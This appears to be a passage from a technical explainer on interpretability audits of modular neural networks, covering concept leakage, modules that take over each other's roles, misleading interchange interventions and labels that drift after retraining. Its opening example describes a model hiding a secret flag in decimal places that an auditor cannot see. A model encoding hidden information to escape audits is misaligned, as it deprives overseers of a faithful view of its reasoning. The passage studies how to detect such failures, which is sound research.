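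Yang's proposed refund system could have this problem. Suppose its checkpoint contains 65.004, and later layers have learned that a 4 in the third decimal place marks a customer who threatened to sue. The auditor's screen shows $65.00, which is the correct refund. Copying the value into another run would copy the hidden 4 too, so an interchange intervention might not reveal it.

Real models have learned similar tricks. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its channel for "young" and used it to predict that a person was male. Leakage like this doesn't lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. One way to look for it is to test whether the properties that should be irrelevant to the answer can predict the answer on their own.

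A low leakage score also does not show that a model relies on its named properties. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for leakage about the answer, while an energy-based model called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image without relying on its named properties. An engineer therefore also needs to change the properties and check whether the answer changes.

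The usual remedy is to make the channel discrete, so that it can carry only "present" or "absent", or one of ten digits. A 16-bit number storing one digit leaves more than 12 bits for other messages, whereas a channel with ten possible values leaves none if the digit is always correct. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), discrete properties prevent leakage but make predictions worse. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a small drop in accuracy when switching from probabilities to yes-or-no properties, from 67.5% to 67.3% on a set of bird images and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. A model that also took account of which properties tend to occur together reached 72.4% and 40.0% with yes-or-no properties.

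Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. If the list of properties omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed properties may be unable to recognise a reptile. People rarely know every relevant property in advance, so a strict bottleneck can make a model inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing extra information but training the model to answer correctly when a person supplies all the properties.

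This argument is reasonable for classifying animals, but it does not apply to a calculator. An arithmetic module needs only two numbers and an operation, so it has no legitimate use for any other information. Dietz and Klakow's calculator already has discrete inputs, though training its reader requires labelled examples. If a channel has to be continuous, an engineer can overwrite 65.004 with exactly 65 and check whether anything except the last decimals changes.

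### Modules that do each other's jobs

A different kind of error appears when several modules are trained together. A neural module network turns a sentence into a short program and runs each step with a small trained network. To check "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it finds the dogs, filters out those that are not black, and compares the counts before and after filtering. The program looks like an explanation of the answer, but the answer can be right even when a module is mislabelled. If "find" returned only the black dogs, for example, "filter" would not be filtering anything.

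*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measures how often this goes wrong. The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so any error had to come from the modules. People marked the objects each module should have selected in 536 examples, and the researchers compared these with the modules' actual selections. The score combines the share of selected objects that were right with the share of right objects that were selected. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the image software sometimes failed to outline the right object.

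| Network | Correct answers | Score for the modules |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module that also ignores overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with both remedies below | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network had by far the worst module score. Its counting module had access to the image, so it could perform "find" and "filter" itself. For one picture, "find" returned meaningless probabilities and the counting module still gave the right number. A module that only adds up the probabilities it receives cannot compensate for such errors, so training has to improve the earlier steps.

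One remedy was to train "find" and "filter" beforehand on labelled objects, and the other was to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. In a model that reads whole sentences, the vector for "car" in "red car" can already contain the colour, so "find" may locate only red cars. With both remedies, the score was 0.47, more than four times the score with the flexible counting module, while accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The score was still far below 0.89, so many of the labels remained unreliable.

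Subramanian and colleagues found a similar trade-off in questions about text. Adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs less accurate. Training some modules on their intended outputs made the modules more accurate without lowering the answer score. For a system trained on "maximum" and "greater than" questions, it also raised the score on new "minimum" and "less than" questions from 32.3 to 78.3. In the image experiments, however, more accurate modules did not help the networks with unfamiliar programs.

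Later work points to the same cause. In the experiment with even and odd digits, Marconato and colleagues combined three remedies, including some digit labels. Two of the methods then recognised the digits with scores of 96.2 and 98.5, but Semantic Loss scored only 47.2. It was the only method with an extra neural layer that predicts the sum, and the researchers suspect that this layer's flexibility made the remedies less effective.

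Fixed weights prevent a compiled adder from taking over another module's job, but they don't stop a trained encoder from doing the addition first. Given 3 + 5, the encoder could calculate 8 and send 8 and 0 to the adder. The adder would return 8 and pass every test of its own arithmetic, and disabling it would still ruin the answer. An engineer would notice the problem only by decoding the adder's inputs or swapping one of them. To prevent it, a designer can make the encoder too simple to add, train it on labelled operands and remove any route around the adder.

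### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Causal tests can also mislead, particularly when a researcher searches for the directions in a hidden state that make a swap succeed. For example, consider a network that has to pass on an input of either 1 or −1, using a hidden state with three relevant numbers, A, B and C. A and C both store the input, but later layers don't use A. B is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would strongly affect the answer, which later layers compute as C + 2B.

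| Run | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a researcher tests the direction in which A and B change equally. The position along it is A + B, which is 1 in the first run and −1 in the second. To copy the second value into the first run, the swap subtracts 1 from both A and B. The answer changes to −1, as it should if this direction carried the input to the output. But in normal use only C carries the input to the output, and the swap succeeded only because it gave B a value that B never normally has.

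In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this effect in language models and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because it also rejects explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. Both sides accept that a misleading but successful swap is mathematically possible, so they mainly disagree about how often it happens. A researcher can check for the effect by swapping A and B separately. In the example, neither swap would change the answer, because later layers ignore A, while B is the same in both runs.

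A successful swap can also lead a researcher to assign an operation to the wrong layer. Suppose one layer stores 3 and 5, and a later layer adds them. The stored numbers can equally well be described by their sum, 8, and their difference, 2. If a researcher replaces the sum with 6 and keeps the difference, the stored numbers become 2 and 4. The later layer then returns 6, as predicted, so the earlier layer appears to contain a finished sum even though it has done no addition. Disabling the later addition would reveal the mistake, because a finished sum would not need it.

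This problem becomes extreme when the translation between hidden states and symbols can be complicated, because the translation itself can then do the calculation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports perfect interchange scores on a grammar task for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Restricting the test to linear translations avoids this, but assumes that the network stores its values in a linear form. Running the same test on a network with random weights is a useful control, because if that network also passes, its success is little evidence about how the trained one works.

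Several explanations may still fit a module that passes good tests. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that one set of components can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several sets of components. Sun and Toneva therefore ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, even if nobody can say how they work.

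The method creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, so each variant should share the original's algorithm. It then checks how often a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the network's own variant is closer only about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted the numbers. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Networks with the same program had high similarity scores. Networks with different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the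 counting networks.

An engineer could use this method to compare a module of uncertain meaning with a compiled network whose program is known. A high score would support the label, and a low score would cast doubt on it. But the method would not detect relabelling like the doubled code modulo 5, because it treats two sets of hidden states as similar if a linear map converts one into the other. It also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task.

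### Labels that go out of date

A module's label can be correct when an engineer tests it and become wrong later. Freezing the module's weights keeps its calculation the same, but further training can still change what the surrounding layers send to it and how they use its output. Suppose the module is an adder, the encoder starts adding 1 to every number, and the layers after the module learn to subtract 2. For 3 + 5, the module receives 4 and 6 and returns 10, and the model correctly answers 8. The module still adds correctly, but a log of its inputs now shows 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5.

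Ordinary training does not penalise such a change, because the final answers stay the same. The model may also stop using the module or use it for something else. Papailiopoulos's models learned to do this with some broken modules during reinforcement learning. Takemura and colleagues cite earlier experiments on systems that learn one task after another, in which reasoning shortcuts persisted unless the researchers kept training the systems on the intended meanings.

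Freezing the encoder and decoder along with the module prevents their codes from changing, although earlier layers can still send the encoder different information. If the encoder has to keep learning, developers can include labelled operands in every later round of training, so that a changed code raises the loss. Tests can never rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only on rare inputs, but repeating them after each update can catch ordinary changes in meaning. These tests should decode the module's inputs and swap its values inside the updated model, because testing the frozen adder by itself would give the same result every time.
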